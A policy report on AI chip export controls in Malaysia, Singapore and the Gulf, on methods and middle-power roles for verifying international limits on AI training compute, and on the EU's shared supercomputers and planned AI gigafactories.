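Before 2025, the United States required licences for advanced chips going to about forty countries, including China and most of the Gulf but not Malaysia or Singapore. In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which would have required a licence almost everywhere, with looser terms for some tiers of countries. Eighteen close allies, such as Japan and Norway, could have imported chips fairly freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes would have got almost none. Most other countries were in a middle tier and would have been capped at roughly 50,000 H100s each through 2027 unless their data centres earned a special authorisation. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) explains that restricting everyone first and granting exemptions later gave the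 Commerce Department leverage. Data centre companies that wanted an exemption would have had to track their chips and regularly report their locations.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. For the next eighteen months it enforced the older, forty-country requirement. Companies with a Chinese parent still needed a licence wherever they operated, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains, but a company with Singaporean owners could take chips into Malaysia without one.

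On 19 November 2026, a week after Nvidia's chief executive resigned in a scandal linked to Megaspeed, a new American rule formally revoked the diffusion rule and extended export licensing to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. American companies can still send chips to their own data centres in these countries if the exporter files monthly reports. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says officials will decide other applications case by case. They will consider how effective the importing country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs American export controls.

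| Period | Malaysia and Singapore | Saudi Arabia | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Licence and national cap | Licence and national cap | Licence and national cap |
| May 2025 to November 2026 | No licence for most buyers | Licence | Licence; from July 2026, none for the government and approved companies |
| Since 19 November 2026 | Licence, except for American companies | Licence, with a presumption of approval | None for the government and approved companies; for others, a licence with a presumption of approval |

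Singapore is on the list despite being a founding member of Pax Silica, and the Commerce Department can add more countries. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, the department has warned that it may respond with import restrictions to governments that tolerate evasion. Such restrictions would affect far more of Malaysia's economy than its data centres.

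### Malaysia's export permit

In March 2025, the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country (Fortune, 2025). By early July, American officials were drafting a rule to restrict chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. On 14 July, Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) announced that anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips, or moving them through the country, needed a permit. The ministry's statement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (MITI, 2025), describes the permit requirement as a way to close a gap while the ministry considered adding the chips to its list of strategic goods.

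The legal basis for Malaysia's chip export controls is narrower than the announcement. The ministry relied on a clause of the Strategic Trade Act that covers goods not on the strategic goods list. Under this clause, a company must give 30 days' notice if it knows or suspects that someone will use the goods for a "restricted activity", which the Act defines in terms of weapons of mass destruction. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) concludes that, on a plain reading, a company without any such suspicion doesn't have to notify anyone. A trader selling servers to a Chinese chatbot developer could honestly say it had no such suspicion. Adding the chips to the list would remove this defence, but a year later Malaysia's notification to the World Trade Organization, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), still described them as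 "unlisted".

The permit also applies only when chips leave the country. Importers don't need one, so the ministry has no ready list of the chips that should be in Malaysia. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has said that some companies rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and re-exported them without using them locally. *Malaysia To Review Alleged NVIDIA Chip Re-Exports, Draft Data Centre Law* reports that the government is still drafting the law that would contain the disclosure duty he announced in November 2026. With those disclosures, officials could compare the chips a company has imported with the chips in its racks, much as Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's imports with Nvidia's count. Serial numbers would make this check much stronger, because an accurate count can still include chips borrowed for the day of the inspection.

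Malaysia's permit has produced few visible results so far. Police have been investigating alleged chip diversion since April 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026), but the trade ministry had announced no finding against Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary by mid-November 2026. Washington made no public promise in return for the permit. Malaysia kept licence-free imports for another sixteen months, but it is hard to say whether the permit helped or American officials were just slow to act.

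### Singapore's fraud cases

Singapore has prosecuted suspected chip diversion under ordinary fraud law. Its police arrested three men in 2025 over servers worth $390 million, according to CNAS (2025), an American security think tank. Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* reports that prosecutors charged them with fraud for misrepresenting where the servers would end up. To win such a case, the state has to prove that someone lied in a commercial deal, so it can prosecute without adopting American export law or taking a view on whether Chinese companies should have the chips.

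This approach is easy for a trading nation to defend, but it has limits. Prosecutors can act only after someone has lied, and often only after the servers have gone. They may also need documents from several countries to prove where the servers went. Fraud is harder to prove if the seller's staff knew the real destination, as American prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case. The quantities involved are also modest. Epoch AI's table includes two cases, worth $250 million and $140 million, that are probably the Singaporean ones. Together they involve about 15,600 H100-equivalents, or 2 per cent of Epoch's median estimate.

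In the much larger Megaspeed investigation, Singaporean police are looking into the company and six people. CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* reports that servers passed through Singapore on their way to Malaysia, and that police are investigating whether they then went elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations. Neither country can easily establish this alone, since Singapore has the declarations and the data centres are in Malaysia. The United States also has evidence, but The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports Singapore's complaint in November that it had "received limited information or assistance" from American officials. A week later, the US put Singapore on its list of diversion risks.

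Stricter enforcement in one country can also shift the business to a neighbouring one. Tom's Hardware describes a Chinese AI company that had rented a Malaysian data centre through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Singapore tightened its checks, the data centre asked the client to set up a Malaysian company instead.

### Conditions on sales to the Gulf

The UAE and Saudi Arabia negotiated terms with Washington before the chips arrived. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales to G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. Each could buy the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". People familiar with the deals declined to describe the security conditions in detail, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*, but some commitments are public. G42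 had already promised to divest from the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, and Humain has said it will not buy from Huawei. G42 runs its chips under a compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment, which follows Commerce Department guidelines, according to Khaleej Times' *US approves advanced AI chip sale to UAE company G42* (2025).

In July 2026 the UAE got much better terms. Its government agencies can now import advanced chips without a licence, and so can eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI. State-owned corporations don't qualify automatically. An American export control officer in the country works with local authorities to monitor trade, according to the rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026). G42 and its subsidiary Core42 also have licence-free access, but only until 6 April 2027. By then they must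 have either become American companies or applied to keep that access, which is a striking demand because G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser.

The UAE's treatment reflects more than good customs work. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) mentions the country's commitment to preventing diversion, but also its military partnership with the United States and its promise to match investments in American data centres. Malaysia cannot offer anything similar. The two Gulf countries got their chips, but outsiders cannot judge whether the conditions attached have stopped diversion, because most of the terms are secret.

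### Checking where a chip is

Inspections take time, and a smuggler can move chips the day after one. An electronic location check could run every hour. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs a reply with a secret key in its hardware, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, which puts a limit on how far away the chip can be:

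maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore queries a chip and receives a valid reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 19 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but cannot get it below that minimum, so a reply within 10 milliseconds rules out China. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip has been diverted, because the network may just be busy.

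The method has weaknesses. Someone who extracts a chip's secret key could answer from another machine. A chip that is switched off, or that runs on a closed network for good security reasons, will not answer, so a missing answer should lead to an inspection before any penalty. Importing countries may also dislike an American company tracking equipment in their ministries and banks. They could reduce this problem by running the servers themselves and telling the US government only which chips had failed the check. The chip's designer would still have to support the system, and chips without a suitable key would need physical inspection.

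### Why renting escapes customs

A chip that stays in the importing country passes every location check, even if its user is in Beijing. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. Fortune (2025), citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that Malaysia was looking into the story. Customs had no shipment to stop because the chips stayed in Malaysia. Epoch AI excludes such rentals from its smuggling estimate because US law generally allowed them at the time.

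The November 2026 rule closes much of this gap. Exporters now need a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). An H100's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second times the bits per operation, or 1,979 × 8, which is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, the figure The Vanguard USA also gives. That many chips would draw only about a megawatt and take just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work among linked sites, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that renting through a non-Chinese intermediary doesn't avoid it either. The main exemption is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as the ranking software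 behind a social media feed.

For Malaysia, this may matter more than smuggling. People in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times. Operators that already rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future chip supplies. Investors reacted before the rule was published. The utility YTL Power, whose data centre business may have Megaspeed as a tenant, lost an eighth of its market value in a few days.

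The rule depends on data centres checking who owns their customers. If a data centre refuses to share the results, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. So the rule works on companies that want more American chips even if the Malaysian government does nothing. It has less effect on a company that already has all the chips it needs and doesn't mind being blacklisted. In that case, a local regulator with the power to demand customer records would help.

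### Informed dependence, or someone else's rules?

Chatham House considers it reasonable for some countries to align with one of the two AI powers. These countries commit to that power's technology in return for better access, security and lower costs, and don't have to build everything themselves. Chatham House calls the careful version of this "informed dependence", in which a government puts the terms in writing, monitors the risks and keeps enough technical skill at home to leave if it has to. The UAE is its main example. Chatham House also acknowledges that a junior partner has few options if the larger one changes its priorities, and may lose access to the rival power's markets.

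In November 2026, opposition member Wan Ahmad Fayhsal asked in Malaysia's parliament whether the country would have to sanction China if Washington did. China is Malaysia's largest trading partner and accounted for 17.7 per cent of its trade in 2025. Malaysia's trade agreement with the United States includes an article on aligning with American export controls, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*. The ministry says Malaysia does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expects companies to take them into account. This position is slightly awkward because the government's own permit names American chips.

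American policy also changes often. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences to sell China Nvidia's H200, a chip more powerful than the H100 (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). A country that had angered Beijing by seizing H200s in December might have seen Washington approve the same chip a month later. Tran argues that committing early in this kind of rivalry can lock a country into one side's technology, and these reversals strengthen the case for caution.

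I would separate two things that the word "alignment" runs together.

A country might want to punish false declarations and track imported chips even if Washington didn't ask, enforcing its own law against anyone who breaks it. Singapore's prosecutions and the import register Malaysia is drafting are examples. Deciding which foreign companies may rent computing power is a political choice, and a government that makes it on Washington's behalf should get something in return.

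The UAE got chips and a named list of approved buyers. Malaysia and Singapore could ask for the evidence behind American allegations, notice before the rules next change, and a clear standard for leaving the list of five. Their cooperation now counts in individual licence decisions, but that is much weaker than a promise. The Commerce Department is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, which gives both governments an early chance to make these requests.

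Even if a country stopped all diversion, its role in compute governance would be limited. It would know which chips were on its territory and could show that they had stayed there, but an approved buyer in Abu Dhabi or Johor could still use them to train almost any model.

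## What part can middle powers play in verifying limits on AI compute?

If governments ever agree to limit AI training, each will need a way to verify that the others are complying. Any effective limit would have to include the United States and China, which would probably insist on doing much of the checking themselves. Middle powers could develop and test the verification methods, a smaller job that very few people are doing. Sweden, Norway and Britain have done similar work for nuclear arms control, with mixed results.

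### A draft limit

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers think superhuman AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a treaty meant to stop anyone from building such AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report its code and data and get written approval from inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of a model that predates the agreement would have a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP, because many such models are already public and nobody can recall them.

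These limits are very strict. The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold and about a five-hundredth of the compute used in the largest known training run. Between 50 and 100 models had passed that level by mid-2025, including China's DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. To slow that improvement, they would also ban research into such algorithms, but research would be harder to police than training. A treaty with a much higher cap would still need most of the same checks on chips.

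Any group of chips that shares a building or a fast connection would have to be in a declared and monitored facility if it exceeded 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares this to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24, so someone who hid a cluster just below the limit would gain little. Existing registers are far less detailed. Norway's starts at 500 kilowatts, while 16 H100s draw about 22 kilowatts.

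### How could inspectors check a limit?

Under the MIRI draft, each country would have 120 days to list its covered clusters, including their locations, chip types, quantities, network links and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the list every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows a distinction from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear facilities and checks whether a country's declaration is correct and whether it is complete. A declaration of clusters is correct if the chips at each listed site match the list, which inspectors can test by counting. It is complete if there are no other sites. Completeness is harder to establish because inspectors have to look for sites a government may be hiding, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*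 (2025) assumes that a determined state might spend billions of dollars on hiding them.

Inspectors would next compare the declaration with chipmakers' sales records, which show how many chips went to each country. They would subtract exports and certified scrap to calculate how many chips the country should have. Because there are so few suppliers, their records would cover most of the world's chips, but chips smuggled into China would still be counted in the totals of the countries that first imported them.

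Power records and satellite images help find large sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate clusters of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which need substations and give off a lot of heat. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. On their assumptions, a hidden cluster of 1,000 could reach the banned level in 12 days and a cluster of 100 in about four months. Clusters of 100 to 1,000 are probably the most worrying, because they are large enough to break the rules quickly and small enough to pass for an ordinary server room. Finding them would depend mostly on sales records, informers and domestic police.

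Inspectors would then visit. They could count chips, read serial numbers, install cameras and seal equipment so that nobody could move it unnoticed. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals worldwide. The MIRI draft also allows challenge inspections, in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. Each country would face at most twenty of these a year.

The technology for inspections exists, but governments and companies may refuse them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield writes that Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control during the Cold War. The agreements of the early 1970s relied instead on satellites, seismographs and spying. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets,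 and AI developers would have at least as much to protect.

Inspectors need data on workloads to find out what the chips have been doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software can identify AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. Researchers got this result with cooperative operators, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who disguises the work. An operator could also split a training run into smaller jobs. For example, the 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP used to train the open model BLOOM could appear in the records as 58 unrelated jobs of 10^22 FLOP each.

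Connecting chips with slow cables makes them harder to use for training, which normally requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does. This precaution is becoming less reliable, because start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. A stronger check, called proof of training, is to repeat part of the work. The developer saves copies of the model during training and a record of the data used, and inspectors rerun a randomly chosen segment and compare the results. Existing versions are not provably secure, and no one has a system that works cheaply at the scale of a frontier model.

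The most ambitious idea is for the chip to count its own operations. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia built them for finding faults, and whoever controls the chip's firmware can access them. A proposed design called FlexHEG would put the AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that counts operations, enforces a licence and erases its secret keys if anyone opens the case. Nobody has manufactured this design or tested it against physical attack.

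| Check | Ansari's rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing declarations with trade data | Available now | Misses smuggled chips |
| Power monitoring | Available now for large sites | Cannot tell training from other heavy computing |
| Physical inspection | Available now | Needs many people and the host's consent |
| Identifying training from usage data | Available now with a cooperative operator | Untested against disguise |
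| International chip registry | Near-term | Existing chips need tracing |
| Proof of training | Needs research | Not provably secure |
| Operation counters fit for a treaty | Needs research | No working prototype |
| Training only with several governments' digital signatures | Speculative | No prototype or agreed procedure |

Ansari finds that most of the methods a treaty would rely on most heavily are also the least developed, with physical inspection the main exception. Counters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and roughly another four years to spread. If work had started in April 2026, they would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari estimates that chipmaking will stay concentrated enough to impose such a design only until between 2032 and 2036. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful and think engineers could retrofit existing chips in one or two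 years if governments were already tracking those chips.

The counters don't have to be tamper-proof. A state with a specialist laboratory could alter a few chips, but altering thousands would be very expensive and would probably leave evidence for inspectors. Ansari worries more about a state planting a flaw at the factory, because every chip from that production run would contain it.

### How much work could inspectors afford to miss?

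A rough calculation shows how good these checks must be. Take a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, that runs at 40 per cent of its peak all year:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP

A training run of 10^25 FLOP is about 8 per cent of the site's total compute. If inspectors can account for 90 per cent of that compute, the remaining 10 per cent could still hide the run. To rule it out, they must account for more than 92 per cent. The required share depends heavily on the limit.

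| Size of hidden run | Share of the site's yearly work | Work inspectors must account for | Equivalent number of chips running all year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 79% | More than 21% | 7,900 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 8% | More than 92% | 800 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.8% | More than 99.2% | 80 |

Power meters are not precise enough to verify the lower limits. If the chips ran at 43.2 per cent of peak speed and the operator reported 40, the unreported work over a year would be enough for a 10^25 FLOP training run. More frequent inspections would help only if inspectors also added up the work on each model over time. A 10^25 FLOP run using the whole site would take nearly a month and be hard to miss, but an operator could instead set aside 800 chips and do 8 per cent of each month's work in secret. An operator with a hundred such sites could use eight chips at each, though training spread so thinly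 would be slow and inefficient.

Random checks could do what meters cannot. Suppose the operator declares every job, the jobs are of equal size, and 8 per cent of the declarations are false because they cover for a secret run. If inspectors rerun *n* jobs at random, their chance of finding at least one false declaration is

1 − 0.92^*n*

which passes 95 per cent at 36 jobs. For a 10^24 run, 0.8 per cent of the declarations would be false and inspectors would need to rerun about 375. Both numbers are manageable. The difficulty is that the same AI job can give slightly different results each time, so inspectors need to know how much difference is innocent. They also need to be sure that the declared jobs cover all the chips.

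A fairly high limit seems better, at least at first. Inspectors could verify a limit of 10^26 FLOP with crude methods that already exist. Enforcing MIRI's limit across thousands of sites would require methods that are still at the laboratory stage.

### What the MIRI draft leaves to other states

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and its first members would be the United States and China. All its decisions would need both countries' consent, and either could veto its technical staff. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP, wherever it took place. A university training a mid-sized model in Oslo would therefore need American and Chinese approval, but the treaty would not require approval from an inspector appointed by Norway. The technical staff would be committed to sharing everything they learned with the United States and China,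 but not with anyone else.

Other members could request a challenge inspection, send a representative to the division that classifies research, propose amendments and attend a review conference every three years. The council could ignore their proposals. It would also have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. Read literally, this rule would let the United States or China block an inspection of its own data centres. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to rely on their intelligence services as well, but most middle powers would have no comparable way to check compliance.

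Supplier countries would lose some control over their exports. The council would have to approve every transfer of chipmaking equipment, even between members, so ASML would need Chinese as well as American consent to ship a machine to Arizona. For the Netherlands, this goes further than the MATCH Act. Countries outside the agreement would face a presumption of denial when buying AI chips, which would give most of them a strong reason to join, whatever the terms.

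Scher and colleagues defend the small council as faster and more realistic, but they leave room to add states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan would have a good case for joining. A country without a chokepoint would need to offer something else, such as a method or laboratory that both leading powers trusted. Even if it had no seat, the council might invite it to discussions and share sensitive information with it.

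### Sweden and Norway's work on nuclear tests

In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could share seismic data to detect underground nuclear explosions. Swedish scientists chaired it for twenty years. The group could not negotiate a treaty, and for much of that time governments were not close to agreeing on one. It wrote technical standards, ran worldwide trials in 1984 and 1991, and began a third in 1995. When governments concluded the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, they already had a working model for its monitoring network. The treaty has not entered into force, but the network operates and detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

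Norway contributed by hosting a large seismic array in the south of the country under a 1968 agreement with the United States. An array combines recordings from many sensors, shifting each one to allow for the time a wave takes to travel between them, so that the signal adds up while random noise partly cancels out. With *N* sensors, the signal improves relative to the noise by up to √*N*, so 25 sensors can make it five times clearer. NORSAR, the research institute that developed around the array, opened a smaller array in 1984 whose design influenced the stations of the treaty network. Norway gained lasting expertise from the original array, which the United States largely paid for.

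A similar group on AI could agree on how to count FLOP, what a declaration should contain and how closely a rerun must match the original. Middle powers could start one without waiting for a treaty. A seismic station in Norway could record a Soviet explosion without Soviet permission because shock waves cross borders, but there is no known signal from which a distant observer could tell whether a data centre's chips are training a model or answering questions. An AI group would therefore need access to real data centres from the beginning, and would have to persuade companies to give it. It also could not take twenty years, given how fast training runs are growing.

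### Inspecting without seeing secrets

A closer precedent for data centres is the project that Britain and Norway began in 2007. They wanted to know whether inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another country had dismantled a warhead, without learning how to build one. Their scientists jointly developed an "information barrier", a detector that measures radiation from a closed container but shows the inspector only a green or red light. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played the nuclear-armed state, Britain supplied the inspectors, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for plutonium.

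The project produced a prototype detector and tested procedures for letting foreign inspectors into a sensitive site. It did not fully resolve the host's worry that the detector might leak secrets, or the inspectors' worry that the host might have tampered with it. Inspectors have not yet used the detector on real warheads under any arms control treaty.

An equivalent for AI would examine a site's records and report only whether any run had exceeded the limit, keeping the developer's model and data private. The two sides would face the same problem of trust, and FlexHEG's designers recommend open-source security components partly so that anyone can examine them. The Cambridge non-profit lowRISC manages the project behind one of these components, OpenTitan, so Britain has relevant expertise.

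The comparison is weakest on what the device has to measure. The nuclear device checked a single object for a single property. Plutonium has a physical signature that its owner cannot change, and the contents of a sealed container stay the same. The AI device would have to work continuously and despite deliberate disguise, because a data centre runs thousands of jobs a day and its operator can design one to look like another.

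The wider comparison with the IAEA also has limits. Border guards can detect radioactive material, but chips give off nothing similar. Inspectors could also never count the copies of a finished model as they might count bombs. Nuclear non-proliferation left five recognised powers with their weapons, whereas MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) emphasises that its proposed agreement would bind the leading powers too. Middle powers would therefore be helping to inspect the strongest countries in AI, which they have seldom managed to do in the nuclear case.

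### Test sites, neutral clusters and inspectors

Britain also has a precedent for offering test sites. Between 1988 and 1990 it held mock weapons inspections at its own sensitive sites to see whether it could prove compliance without giving away secrets. Tom Milton (2026), in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, suggests doing the same in the government's AI Growth Zones (areas set aside for data centres) and on its Isambard supercomputers. Milton runs Amodo, a Sheffield company that develops verification technology, and acknowledges a commercial interest.

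Testing verification methods is a good role for middle powers because a government can experiment on its own machines without anyone's consent. One team could hide a training run among a supercomputer's normal work, and another could try to find it using only power readings, network data and logs. After enough rounds, they would know how often the method missed a run and how often it raised a false alarm. Ansari found no published false alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Inviting American and Chinese engineers to watch would make the results more persuasive. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and Milton credits this with helping both countries accept the methods.

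A neutral country could also host the computers that repeat parts of a training run. American inspectors would not trust results from a Chinese machine, nor would Chinese inspectors trust results from an American one, so some researchers have proposed a cluster that both sides trust. The cluster could be small, since 100 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed could repeat 1 per cent of a 10^25 FLOP run in about 29 days. At 2025 prices, the chips would cost roughly $3 million. Security would cost much more, because the cluster would temporarily hold copies of some of the world's most valuable models, and every major intelligence service would want to break in. Switzerland's neutrality makes it an obvious candidate politically, but would not protect the cluster from intrusion.

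Scher and colleagues mention, but do not include in their draft, a bolder version in which the leading powers would move important AI hardware to third countries. If either power withdrew from the agreement, the host could seize or destroy that power's chips. Few governments would want to be hosts, because a host that seized American or Chinese property in a crisis would face retaliation from a far stronger country.

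Supplying inspectors is less dangerous for middle powers and would probably be welcome. The United States places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Placing two at each of the 132 AI-equipped cloud regions in Hawkins and colleagues' census would alone take 264 people. They would need to understand both AI training and hardware security. The MIRI draft requires both the country requesting a challenge inspection and the country receiving it to accept the team, so qualified people from a third country could be useful if Washington and Beijing rejected each other's candidates.

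Inspectors would need training, and Finland has shown how a small country can provide it. Its institute for verifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, at the University of Helsinki, analyses samples and has taught chemists from developing countries for decades. An AI equivalent could also help countries such as Kenya or Malaysia check declarations at home. However, its course would need rewriting every year, because AI changes faster than chemistry.

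### What governments fund now

Very little public money goes to verifying limits on compute. Milton estimates that the world has spent less than £15 million on technical verification for international agreements, and that about fifteen engineers work on it full time. Milton is an interested party, but *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) also describes the field as a small group of engineers. Demand for verification tools has grown faster than funding. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build them.

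Britain funds the most relevant work among middle powers, but its main programmes focus on how AI systems behave, not on compute limits. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* reports £10.5 million for a centre at the National Physical Laboratory that will develop ways to test whether AI systems are safe and reliable. ARIA, a government agency for ambitious research, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI that seeks mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. ARIA recently moved £18 million into the programme's software tools. Nora Ammann, who leads the programme, also helped propose FlexHEG, so the expertise overlaps.

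The UK AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous capabilities. According to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, wants to share the institute's lessons with France, Germany and Canada. This cooperation covers model evaluations, which can show that a model is dangerous but not that a country has stayed within a training limit. In August 2026 Milton was still urging the institute to set up a verification team. No middle power appears to have announced a dedicated programme for checking compute limits, not even Norway or Sweden, despite their history.

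The United States may be the first to develop methods for verifying limits on AI compute. The American think tank IFP recommends a consortium of government and industry that would build hardware test sites and a fully verifiable data centre. The centre would speed up the engineering, but China would have little reason to trust methods that only Americans had tested. Middle powers could contribute independent tests, provided they published the results and let both the United States and China examine the equipment.

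Middle powers could begin cheaply by testing verification methods. Amodo is building a pilot in Sheffield to verify that chips are only running inference, and Milton has invited the AI Security Institute to try to defeat it by disguising training as inference. The institute already has the AI expertise, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre could supply the attackers. If the attackers succeeded, negotiators would know not to rely on the method.

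## What can countries gain by acting as a region or a club?

Britain could test verification methods on its own machines, but many other tasks are too expensive for one middle power or have no effect outside its borders. A group of countries can share machines that no member would buy alone. It can also align rules, so that a developer can't avoid a reporting duty by moving to another member country, and share the experts who inspect data centres and evaluate models. Pooled compute gets most of the money and attention, but it gives governments influence over AI development only if they attach conditions to its use.

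### The EU's shared supercomputers

The EU has the most developed system of shared compute, which it buys through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), founded in 2018. Its board consists of the European Commission, 38 participating states and three private members (EuroHPC JU, *Info session AI Gigafactories*, 2026). EuroHPC JU receives about €4.1 billion from three EU programmes, and national governments match the EU's contributions.

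EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) reports twelve supercomputers deployed so far. Researchers, companies and public bodies apply for time on them. EuroHPC JU is also setting up 19 "AI factories" in 16 countries, at a cost of €2.6 billion. These supercomputing centres offer AI computing and free support to start-ups and small companies. Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende* reports that in November 2026 some of the AI factories were running and others were still under construction.

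The most powerful of these machines is JUPITER in Germany, with about 24,000 H100-equivalents. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, in about 12 days and 10^26 in four months. The EU could therefore train a model above that threshold on a machine it already shares, but JUPITER's other users would have to wait. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 70 times as much compute as JUPITER has.

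### What the gigafactories would add

In July 2026, EuroHPC JU invited bids for up to seven much larger sites, called AI gigafactories. Each would cost at least €4–5 billion, according to EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026). Private consortia would build and run them. The EU and national governments would promise to buy computing time and would start paying once each site opened.

| Minimum per site | Medium (four planned) | Large (three planned) |
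|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| H100-equivalents after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Power for computing after expansion | 120 MW | 150 MW |
| EU money for the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for the expansion, not yet approved | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

National governments must at least match the EU's €5 billion share. The Commission expects €10 billion of public money and €20 billion of private investment in total. Only €1 billion of the EU's share is available now, and the rest depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments have not yet agreed on.

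If all seven sites opened at the minimum size, they would have 220,000 H100-equivalents in total, fewer than the single data centre in Memphis that Anthropic rents from xAI. After expansion they would have at least 600,000, or about 3 per cent of what chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. By the time the sites open, in 2028 at the earliest, the world total will be much larger.

The power requirement is more demanding than the chip requirement. A large site must provide 150 megawatts for 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.5 kilowatts each, which is roughly what actual H100s need. Chips like the B200 need about 0.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so the same power could support about 167,000. With such chips, the seven expanded sites would hold about a million H100-equivalents. The Commission claims that the gigafactories and AI factories together would more than double the EU's AI computing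 capacity (Quartz, 2026). It is probably assuming that consortia will build more than the minimum, because the seven sites must provide only 0.93 gigawatts between them, while Europe 2031 projects that Europe, including Britain and Norway, will have about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

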